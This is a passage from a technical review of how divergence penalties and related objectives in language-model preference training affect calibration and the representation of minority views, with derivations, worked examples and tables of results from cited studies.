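*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents, extends the analysis to events with several possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on how much the scores vary under each outcome. In a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division raised a faithfulness score by 0.06 on average. That score measures how faithfully the model's stated confidence reflects its own uncertainty, which is different from calibration.

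These results show that the algorithm can affect calibration separately from the penalty. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL would not correct the way GRPO weighs gains and losses. But removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores calibration only because the reward was already a proper score. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO maximises an increasing function of the probability of being correct. Both that function and the expected reward, which is maximised without the division, are highest when the model is certain to answer correctly.

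### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The forecasts in those experiments are a form of verbalised confidence, and training scored them directly. Ordinary preference training doesn't score verbalised confidence, and it seems to have a worse effect on it than on token probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense also prompted their six models to state a percentage confidence for each of the four options in turn. With these stated percentages, average ECE rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the tuned models with the chat format. When they instead asked whether each option was correct and measured the probability of the token "true", ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29. Neither pair of figures is directly comparable with the earlier MMLU table, where the probabilities of the four letters could not add up to more than 100%. Here, a model could assign high confidence to every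 option, although only one is right. A model that gave all four options 95% confidence would have an ECE of 0.70, and several of the tuned models came close to that with their stated percentages.

Calibration also depends on whether an answer appears in the model's turn or the user's. The same researchers placed answers in each position and asked the models how likely each answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points for the "true" token, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". The models had not chosen most of these answers, so the difference comes from where the text appeared. A model that simply agreed with its user would be expected to show the opposite pattern. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration without any change to the weights.

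Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its probabilities are more reliable. Tian and others (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, while Ni and others (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) contrasts the two studies and shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same.

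Two newer comparisons favour token probabilities over stated confidence, with qualifications. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the ECE was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. But the researchers had first rescaled the token probabilities to match the models' accuracy, which gave that measure an advantage. Each measure also carried some information that the other lacked about when a model would decline to answer.

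*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on a version of MMLU in African languages. Token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.43 versus 0.56. In English the two were about equal, so English-only tests would not have shown this difference.

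## Can the choice of divergence protect calibration?

A divergence penalty can protect calibration by keeping the policy close to a well-calibrated reference model. Any of the usual divergences can do this if β is large enough, but neither forward nor reverse KL offers much protection at the values developers normally use. Wang and colleagues made the main attempt to link divergence and calibration, with a theorem and an experiment, but they did not test factual answers. The evidence is better for methods that correct a model's confidence after preference training.

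### A bound based on drift

Wang and colleagues compare the ECE of two policies, π₁ and π₂. They argue that the difference is at most a function of the divergence between them, and that this function shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For KL, the bound is

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ E_x[ 2√(2·KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)) ].

If π₂ is a well-calibrated reference model, a policy π₁ that has barely moved from it should be well calibrated too.

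The proof measures miscalibration separately for each prompt, as the average gap between an answer's probability and its chance of being right. This gap can change by at most four times the total variation distance between the two policies. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most √(KL/2), so the gap can change by at most 4√(KL/2), which equals 2√(2·KL).

ECE cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless once KL passes 0.125 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The bound guarantees that ECE rises by no more than 0.05 only if KL stays below about 0.0003 nats. Trained models often drift much further. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports an average of 6.76 nats for a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. But that figure is for whole reviews, and KL adds up over tokens, so the drift on a one-word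 factual answer could be much smaller.

The bound also gives no reason to prefer one divergence to another. Total variation is symmetric, so the same formula holds for forward and reverse KL. The Jensen-Shannon version, 4√(2·JS), reaches 1 at a divergence of only 0.031. But Jensen-Shannon is about a quarter of KL when two distributions are similar, so both versions stop being useful after roughly the same amount of drift.

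The first step of the proof contains a mistake. ECE groups answers from different prompts by confidence, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel, whereas the proof takes the gap for each prompt separately. In an example adapted from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), the answer to one yes-or-no question is yes and the answer to another is no. A model that assigns 50% to each answer on both questions is perfectly calibrated, because half its answers are right. If it instead assigns 51% to the right answer on both questions, its 51% answers are always right and its 49% answers are always wrong. ECE rises from 0 to 0.49, although KL is only 0.0002 and the bound would allow an increase of 0.04.

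Such jumps should be rare. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proves that, for a finite set of inputs, they can occur only at models that give several inputs exactly the same probability. A more general problem is that the per-prompt gap doesn't measure calibration. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 70% on every question, and that answer is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero but its average per-prompt gap is 0.42. Keeping that gap steady therefore doesn't guarantee a low ECE.

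### ECE during f-DPO training

Wang and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH dialogues with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and tracked ECE under reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and three α-divergences. ECE rose during training, but it rose less when β was larger. Both trends fit the idea that drift harms calibration. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about which divergence harms it least.

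They converted the policy's scores for the chosen and rejected responses in each HH pair into probabilities, so ECE measured how well the policy's confidence matched raters' choices. The test did not involve factual questions. If a rater chose a polite answer with a wrong date over a curt one with the right date, a policy that favoured the polite answer would count as correct. According to Slocum and colleagues, raters disagree on 37% of HH pairs, so a policy that was 99% sure of every choice would be badly overconfident, whatever it knew about the facts.

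Even a low ECE under forward KL would be hard to interpret, because the policy might have stayed close to its reference model simply by learning little. In the diversity experiment, which used the same model and dataset, the policy trained with forward KL barely learned the preferences.

### When raters know no more than the model

We can use the target distributions to work out how each penalty affects confidence about facts. Suppose each question in a set has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 70% on every question, and it is calibrated, so A is right on 70% of them. Suppose also that raters know no more than the model does, and that 70% of them prefer A on every question, whether or not A is right. The appropriate confidence in A is still 70%.

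The reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL target multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the tenth power:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = (7/3) · (7/3)^10 = (7/3)^11 ≈ 11,000.

The model is now 99.99% confident in A. With forward KL, the target must satisfy 0.3/π\*(B) − 0.7/π\*(A) = 8.47, which gives A a probability of 96.7%.

| Model | Confidence in A | How often A is right | ECE | Log loss |
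|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.61 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 96.7% | 70% | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 99.99% | 70% | 0.30 | 2.80 |

Forward KL has a much lower log loss, because log loss heavily penalises mistakes made with near certainty, but its ECE is only slightly lower. Someone who relies on answers given with 97% confidence will be wrong 30% of the time, the same as someone who relies on answers given with 99.99% confidence.

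Both targets are overconfident because they count the same evidence more than once. In the earlier Bayesian reading of the reverse KL target, exp(r/β) was the likelihood. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls it a pseudo-likelihood, and the term fits here because the raters' preferences contain no new evidence. If web text and raters share a misconception, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the reference model's odds already reflect it. The target then multiplies those odds by the raters' odds, ten times at β = 0.1.

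At β = 1, the reverse KL target counts the raters' view only once and gives A 84.5%. This is still too high here, though it would be right if the raters' view were an independent source that was correct 70% of the time.

Changing the direction of the KL doesn't solve this problem. Under any f-divergence penalty with a strictly convex f, the answer with the higher reward gains probability, so confidence in A always ends up above 70%. The divergence and β determine how far above 70% it ends up. Reverse KL with β = 0.33 gives the same target as forward KL with β = 0.1. To keep confidence in A at or below 75%, β would have to be at least 3.4 for reverse KL or 3.2 for forward KL. Both are more than 30 times the top of the usual range.

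The outcome is different if raters can tell which answer is right. Suppose 70% of them prefer the right answer on every question. When that answer is B, the reverse KL target moves from 70% confidence in A to 99.95% confidence in B, so the model's near certainty is justified. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so it works the same way whether or not the raters are informed.

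A program that checks answers is the extreme case of an informed rater. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a correctness reward, a penalty in either KL direction keeps the target below 100% accuracy. If the reference model is right 70% of the time and β = 0.1, the target is right 97.2% of the time under forward KL and 99.998% under reverse KL. The probability left on wrong answers depends on β and the reference model's accuracy, not on how often the trained model will be wrong on new questions.

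Training can make a model almost equally confident in its answers to all new questions. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

### No direct test on factual questions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the divergence penalty in preference training and measured calibration on factual questions. Slocum and colleagues ran f-DPO with seven settings from reverse to forward KL, but only in their diversity tests. Their calibration tests compare DPO with their own method, which improves calibration by changing the weight on entropy. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares three divergences on Qwen2.5-1.5B but reports only how well the models rank responses. Reverse KL did best, ranking 56.7% of pairs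 correctly.

The closest evidence comes from distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's next-token probabilities. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that once forward KL training converges, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining KL between them. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. Reverse KL usually makes the student more certain. If the student starts close to the teacher and can match it, forward and reverse KL behave almost identically.

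These results are about entropy and don't show whether the answers are right. A less certain student is better calibrated only if it would otherwise have been overconfident. Forward KL distillation also fits the student to a fixed distribution, while a forward KL penalty does not.

Reverse KL can also produce good calibration when the training target contains sensible confidences. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The teacher is almost certain because it has the solution, and the student learns to state the same certainty without having the solution. To fix this, they kept the reverse KL loss but had the student attempt each question several times, then replaced the stated confidence in the training text with the share of attempts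 that succeeded.

On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence was 59 percentage points above its accuracy before training, 13 points above after one form of ordinary self-distillation, and 3 points below with the corrected confidences. The correction worked less well for Olmo 3 7B, where the gap was 32 points after ordinary self-distillation and 23 with the correction. Zhang and colleagues blame ordinary self-distillation for overconfidence, but it narrowed the gap in all their comparisons because accuracy rose by more than confidence did.

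### Correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. It divides the model's logits, the scores that are converted into probabilities, by a number T chosen on held-out questions. A T above 1 lowers confidence but doesn't change which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

In the 70% example, the reverse KL target raises the reference odds to the eleventh power, and T = 11 undoes this exactly. The same T works for other questions where the raters' split matches the model's confidence. The forward KL target needs a different T for each confidence level. For forward KL, the table uses T = 4, which is right for the 70% questions.

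| Reference confidence and accuracy | Reverse KL target | After T = 11 | Forward KL target | After T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98.9% | 60% | 91.5% | 64% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 70% | 96.7% | 70% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 90% | 99.6% | 80% |

Reverse KL makes the model more overconfident, but in this idealised case its overconfidence is easier to correct. Real models don't reach their targets exactly, and raters' splits won't match the reference model's confidence as closely.

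Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose more training instead. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. After DPO or RLHF, a policy often favours the chosen response by more than the share of people who prefer it. They argue that the same collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The 70% example shows how this could happen, but they did not vary β or the preference data to test this explanation.

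Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (school science). The loss is −log π(correct letter), with no separate term for calibration. This is ordinary log loss, so the improvement fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues.

Xiao and colleagues tested three models trained with DPO and a fourth, Vicuna, which they describe as trained with RLHF. The table shows ECE for the most likely answer, first on new questions from the same three datasets and then on ARC-Challenge, a science test they left out of training.

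| Model | Same datasets: before | Temperature scaling | CFT | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT was better on the familiar datasets for all four models, though only slightly for Olmo and Mistral. It also raised accuracy there by one to four percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, it was much better for Olmo and Mistral, slightly worse for Vicuna and about equal for Tülu.

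The ranking changes under classwise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all four letters instead of only the most likely one. On the familiar datasets, temperature scaling had the lower classwise ECE for every model (for Tülu, 0.034 against 0.058). A developer who needs calibrated probabilities for multiple-choice answers could reasonably try temperature scaling first, because it requires no retraining.

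A second version of CFT also trains on the text of the questions. It sorts questions into groups by confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and adds a penalty that pulls confidence towards that accuracy. On the familiar datasets, this version raised accuracy from 43–63% to 60–85%, but its ECE was still 0.05 to 0.10. On ARC-Challenge, it was about as accurate as plain CFT, so the extra accuracy was largely specific to the training datasets.

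Xiao and colleagues argue that above a certain accuracy, a model can't be perfectly calibrated. For the ECE in the table, any such limit must come from what the network can learn, not from mathematics alone, because a model that is right 83% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every chosen answer 83% confidence.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether either method works for longer answers.

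## What happens to minority views?

Even with a perfect reward model and a penalty strength of 1, a model's answers may not match the views of a population, because they also depend on how often the reference model gave each answer before preference training. No choice of divergence removes that dependence. Developers lose some information about minorities even earlier, when they fit a single reward to everybody's choices.

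### Preference collapse

At β = 0.1, the reverse KL target nearly eliminates a view held by 20% of raters, and the obvious remedy is to raise β to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this works only if the reference model is neutral. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and the reference model gives A a share q of the probability. At β = 1, the target gives A a share of

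qp / ( qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) ).

The table applies this to a population in which 60% prefer A. The last column uses the earlier formula for β = 0.1.

| Reference share of A | Target share at β = 1 | Target share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |

If the reference model gives the majority's answer a probability of 10% and the minority's 90%, then with β = 1 the tuned model gives the majority's answer less often than the minority's. A large β therefore favours the view the reference model favoured, and a small β favours the majority of raters. In the Bayesian reading, the reference model is a prior, which is useful when it adds evidence. But once developers have counted how many raters hold a view, its frequency in web text adds little evidence about that number.

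Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model gives a response almost no probability, the trained model will hardly ever produce it, even if many raters prefer it. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model's split between the two responses was often close to 0/100, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. One likely reason for the reference model's extreme splits is that the responses differ in length. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a 30-token response is about 1,000 times less likely than a 20-token one.

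This evidence overstates the danger to opinions because it compares the probabilities of individual responses. The probability of a view is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of expressing it, so the reference model may object to a policy half the time even if one long objection is 1,000 times less likely than one short endorsement.

### Why another divergence does not remove the bias

Xiao and colleagues argue that the bias persists under any f-divergence. Their formula for the other divergences omits the multiplier λ, so it does not give the exact target, but the conclusion follows from the earlier rule about equal rewards. If raters split 50/50 between two responses, both have the same reward, and the tuned model keeps the reference model's odds between them under every strictly convex f. If those odds are 90/10, they stay at 90/10 for any β.

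Forward KL makes little difference in the 60/40 population either. At β = 1, it gives A 92.7% with the 90/10 reference model and 15.2% with the 10/90 one, compared with 93.1% and 14.3% under reverse KL.

When β = 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability, reverse KL reproduces the raters' shares exactly, as in the earlier 80/20 comparison. Xiao and colleagues point out that other divergences generally do not, so reverse KL is the best choice in this respect.

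### A regulariser that reproduces the raters' shares

Xiao and colleagues then work backwards from the result they want. They replace the divergence penalty with an unknown bonus R that depends only on the policy's probability for a response, and maximise

Σ π(y) [ r(y) + R(π(y)) ].

At the maximum, every response must satisfy

r(y) + d/dπ [ π R(π) ] = λ.

The desired policy gives each response its Bradley-Terry share, π(y) = exp(r(y))/Z, which means that r(y) = log π(y) + log Z. Substituting this for the reward gives

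d/dπ [ π R(π) ] = −log π + constant,

and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants don't affect which policy is best, because their terms have the same average under every policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. The objective, which Xiao and colleagues call preference matching, is therefore the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, where the entropy has a weight of exactly 1.

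A reverse KL penalty at β = 1 consists of this entropy bonus and a term that depends on the reference model. Preference matching keeps only the entropy bonus, so a model trained on the preferences of a population split 60/40 produces 60/40 output regardless of its starting point.

### Preference matching in text

Dropping the reference model also removes a penalty on unreadable text. Most possible token strings are nonsense, and the reward model has not learned to score them very low. When Xiao and colleagues applied preference matching directly to OPT-1.3B, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. (Perplexity is the inverse of the average token probability, so high values suggest unnatural text.) The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

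Entropy over strings also differs from fairness between views, because a view gains influence when there are more ways to express it. Suppose the 60% view has three equally good wordings and the 40% view has nine. Matching gives each wording a probability in proportion to exp(r), so each majority wording is 1.5 times as likely as each minority wording. The odds of the majority view are then 1.5 × 3/9, or 0.5, and it gets only a third of the output.

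To keep the text readable, Xiao and colleagues use the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and the ordinary reverse KL penalty elsewhere. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Whole paragraphs almost never have probabilities that high, so the thresholds presumably apply to single tokens, although the proof concerns whole responses. A view that the reference model rarely expresses may fall below the threshold, where the bias from the reverse KL penalty remains.

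They trained both models on the HH dialogues and measured the divergence between each model's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's preferences. Lower divergence means a closer match. The table shows the settings behind their main reported improvements of 29% and 41%.

| Model | Method | Divergence from reward model | Average length in tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
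| Llama-2-7B | KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 |
| | Preference matching | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 |
| | Preference matching | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 |

Oddly, the entropy bonus lowered entropy. The reported values are too small to be totals for responses of 100 tokens or more, so they are probably averages per token. If so, the total entropy of a Llama response rose from roughly 113 to 200, because the responses became more than twice as long. The closer match may also come partly from length. Average lengths never exceeded 257 tokens, which suggests a cap, and two responses that both reach the cap will have more similar probabilities than a short response and a long one.

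The experiments show that the output matches a reward model more closely, but they do not compare the output with people's views. The closer match is useful only if the reward model represents the population well.

### What a single reward leaves out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

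Suppose mentioning the grant leaves 80% of students worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20%, who are poorer, better off by 20 units each. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but the comparisons show only an 80/20 vote against it. The comparisons would be the same if the poorer students gained 0.1 units instead of 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

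The fitted reward recovers the ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. B wins 72.5% of its comparisons, A wins 55% and C wins 22.5%, so B gets the highest reward even though most raters rank A first.

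Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes shows what perfect preference matching would produce.

| Answer | People who rank it first | Output under preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 33% |
| B | 45% | 55% |
| C | 0% | 12% |

The model would give C 12% of the time, although C is nobody's first choice. "Matching preferences" therefore means matching the shares implied by the reward model, which agree with the population's first choices only when the Bradley-Terry assumption fits. Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their views. If the first group pretended to prefer C to B, A would rank first.

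Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when raters belong to distinct groups, the fitted preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also prove a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. The bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

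In the experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences, and a single reward model learned from their combined choices. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
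| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage to minority views occurs by the time the majority is twice the size of the minority. When it is ten times the size, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance, even before any divergence penalty has had an effect.

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is to sort annotators into groups by their choices, fit a reward model to each group, and train the policy for whichever group is currently worst off. In a test on only 50 prompts with one pair of groups, this raised the minority's win rate over the starting model to 60%, compared with 45% for a single reward model trained on 10-to-1 data. The majority's win rate was also slightly higher, at 57.5% compared with 55.1%.

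Both groups can gain when their wishes are compatible. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. No such compromise is possible when the groups' views are directly opposed. If each group values only its own answer, doing the best for the worst-off group means giving each answer half the time, whether the minority is 40% of the population or 1%. This protects minorities, but it doesn't represent them in proportion to their size.

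Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) draws on opinion polling research to stress that the choice of candidate answers also matters. If both answers support a policy, annotators who oppose it cannot express their view.

### What opinion surveys show

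Researchers can measure representation directly by asking a model questions that people have answered in a survey. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early example, put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. Base models' answers were closer to those of the US population overall.

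Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in newer models in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They used 59 Pew questions about the economy, each with four options, and tested three base models and their post-trained versions in two ways. First, the models played survey participants and answered repeatedly in their own words, and an AI judge assigned each answer to an option. Second, the models stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the total variation distance from the real survey, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match it. The figures are averages for the whole US sample and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

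| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the sampled answers much less representative, even though the researchers sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. But the base models were a weak baseline, scoring about the same as giving each option 25%, which would score 0.271. They did better on a measure that treats "strongly agree" as closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly disagree", beating the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

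The two larger post-trained models stated the percentages more accurately than their base versions, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.142. Post-trained Qwen can therefore describe the spread of opinion far better than it reproduces it. A researcher who needs to know how many people hold a view would do better to ask a model for percentages than to count sampled answers.

Asking a post-trained model to answer as a member of a group introduces another error. The post-trained models' answers differed between groups about twice as much as the survey responses did, which suggests stereotyping. The base models' answers differed only about 70% as much as the survey responses.

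Grief-Albert and colleagues do not establish which stage of post-training causes the loss. In the Olmo 3 7B Instruct model, supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the diversity lost on PRISM's contested prompts, so preference training may not be the main cause in their study either.

The problem extends beyond political opinion. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models predict human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap is small on average, but it has grown over successive generations of Qwen.

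Some of the damage comes from overconfidence rather than from less accurate predictions of what people think. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict the next one. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B was right 40.4% of the time, close to the base model's 42.1%. But its log loss was 4.10, compared with the base model's 1.50, because it gave far too little probability to answers other than its top choice. Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76 after instruction tuning.

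Sorensen and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the base model with ordinary log loss on many examples from the same source, such as one person's survey answers. This lowered Gemma's loss to 1.36, with 42.6% accuracy, on a survey that was not in the training data. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) also fine-tunes on survey data, teaching the model how answers shift between people of different backgrounds. Its method outperformed earlier ones on five surveys and reduced the number of real responses needed by up to 69%. Both methods improve representation by training on data on what people think, without changing the divergence in a preference objective.

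### Three meanings of fair representation

Researchers disagree about what a model should do with minority views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three goals. Suppose 50% of residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change.

- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.
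- Under Overton pluralism, it covers all three positions in its response.
- Under steerable pluralism, it answers from whichever perspective the user specifies, such as that of someone with limited mobility.

In the 29 papers that met their strictest criteria, Wu and Bodhwani counted 18 uses of the distributional goal, 16 of the steerable one and only 4 of the Overton one. (Some papers count more than once.)

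The case for proportional shares is strongest when many outputs stand in for a population, as in a simulated survey. Slocum and colleagues also worry that a model that always gives the majority's answer will reinforce dominant views as more people rely on it for information. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80. But a manager who asks once would get a single recommendation drawn at random, and an estimate of the percentages would be more useful.

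The same objection applies to most conversations. If a model answers a question about car-free streets in proportion to public opinion, one user in five reads only the case for no change. The answers represent opinion fairly as a group, but no individual user learns that people disagree. Each user learns more from an answer that covers all three positions, though it can make a fringe view look as popular as a common one unless it also gives the percentages.

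Steering lets users choose the perspective they hear, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that it could increase polarisation and create echo chambers. The exaggerated group differences in the Pew experiment are another reason for caution, because they show that a model can respond strongly to the word "Republican" and still misrepresent what Republicans think.

Proportional representation also depends on the choice of population. No single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Santurkar and colleagues also note that matching a group's views may be undesirable if those views are racist. They therefore present their survey measure as a diagnostic tool and warn against optimising for it blindly.

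A model can match the chosen population perfectly overall and still be badly wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of a proposal and the other 20% in favour. A model that swaps the two groups' levels of support still matches the overall 50/50 split, but its answers for each group are wrong by 60 percentage points. A model can also have a small average error while never giving a minority's answer. If people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, the total variation distance is only 0.1.

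The divergence penalty affects the distributional goal most directly, because that goal concerns the probabilities of different responses. A model can meet the Overton goal by giving the same balanced answer every time. Steering depends on how answers change with the stated perspective, and a single pooled reward may never have captured those changes.

### Noise and facts

Proportional shares make sense only if disagreement between raters reflects their views. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in the HH data is probably random error. If so, giving extra weight to the majority helps correct errors, as a vote among several careless raters would. They offer this as one possible reason why their method produced worse text when they pushed it towards proportional shares.

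Developers cannot tell from a fitted reward whether a minority preference is a labelling error or a firmly held view, but they could ask the same people again. If nearly all of them repeat their choices a week later, the disagreement is probably genuine.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. On the HH dataset, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on helpfulness labels, 77% on harmlessness labels, and only 53% on a mix of the two. The drop shows that the raters applied different standards. A wide range of scores would not by itself identify a minority opinion, because random error also widens the range.

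A different objection is that a model that matched public opinion would repeat common errors on questions of fact. If a quarter of the public believes that antibiotics kill viruses, the model would tell a quarter of the patients who asked that they do. Xiao and colleagues accept this point and want shares to match only where no single answer is correct. But their training objective applies the same regulariser to every prompt, so somebody would have to sort the prompts first. Many political questions are hard to sort because they mix fact and opinion. For example, users often ask in the same sentence whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, which is a question for economists, and how many lost jobs would be acceptable, which is a matter of opinion.

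## Which other changes to the objective preserve spread?

If two answers earn the same reward, every penalty based on a strictly convex f keeps them in the proportions the reference model gave them. In the earlier mathematics example, the algebraic solution stays 30 times as likely as the geometric one. Three methods can change those odds by altering another part of the objective. Soft Preference Learning puts separate weights on the two terms of the reverse KL penalty, MARA raises the reward of good answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and MaD-RL adds a reward for producing a chosen mix of answers.

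All three produced more variety than standard training in at least some tests. The clearest gains came when researchers could list in advance the kinds of answer they wanted. The gains on open-ended text were smaller or depended on the measure.

### Two weights instead of one

Slocum and colleagues start from the earlier split of reverse KL into a cross-entropy, −E_π[log π_ref(y)], and the negative of the policy's entropy, −H(π). In ordinary preference training β multiplies both, so a developer who wants more entropy must also accept a stronger pull towards the reference model. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight, α, which is unrelated to the α-divergences:

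maximise E_π[r(y)] + α H(π) + β E_π[log π_ref(y)].

At the maximum, every response must satisfy

r(y) − α(log π(y) + 1) + β log π_ref(y) = λ, so π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α equal to β gives the usual reverse KL target. Replacing exp(r(y)) with the share p of raters who prefer the response, as before, turns the target into

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α).

α therefore sets how far the target exaggerates the majority, while β/α sets how much influence the reference model keeps. Take the 80/20 disagreement with a neutral reference model and β = 0.1. The minority's answer gets 0.0001% of the output under ordinary training (α = 0.1), 0.1% at α = 0.2, 3% at α = 0.4 and the full 20% at α = 1.

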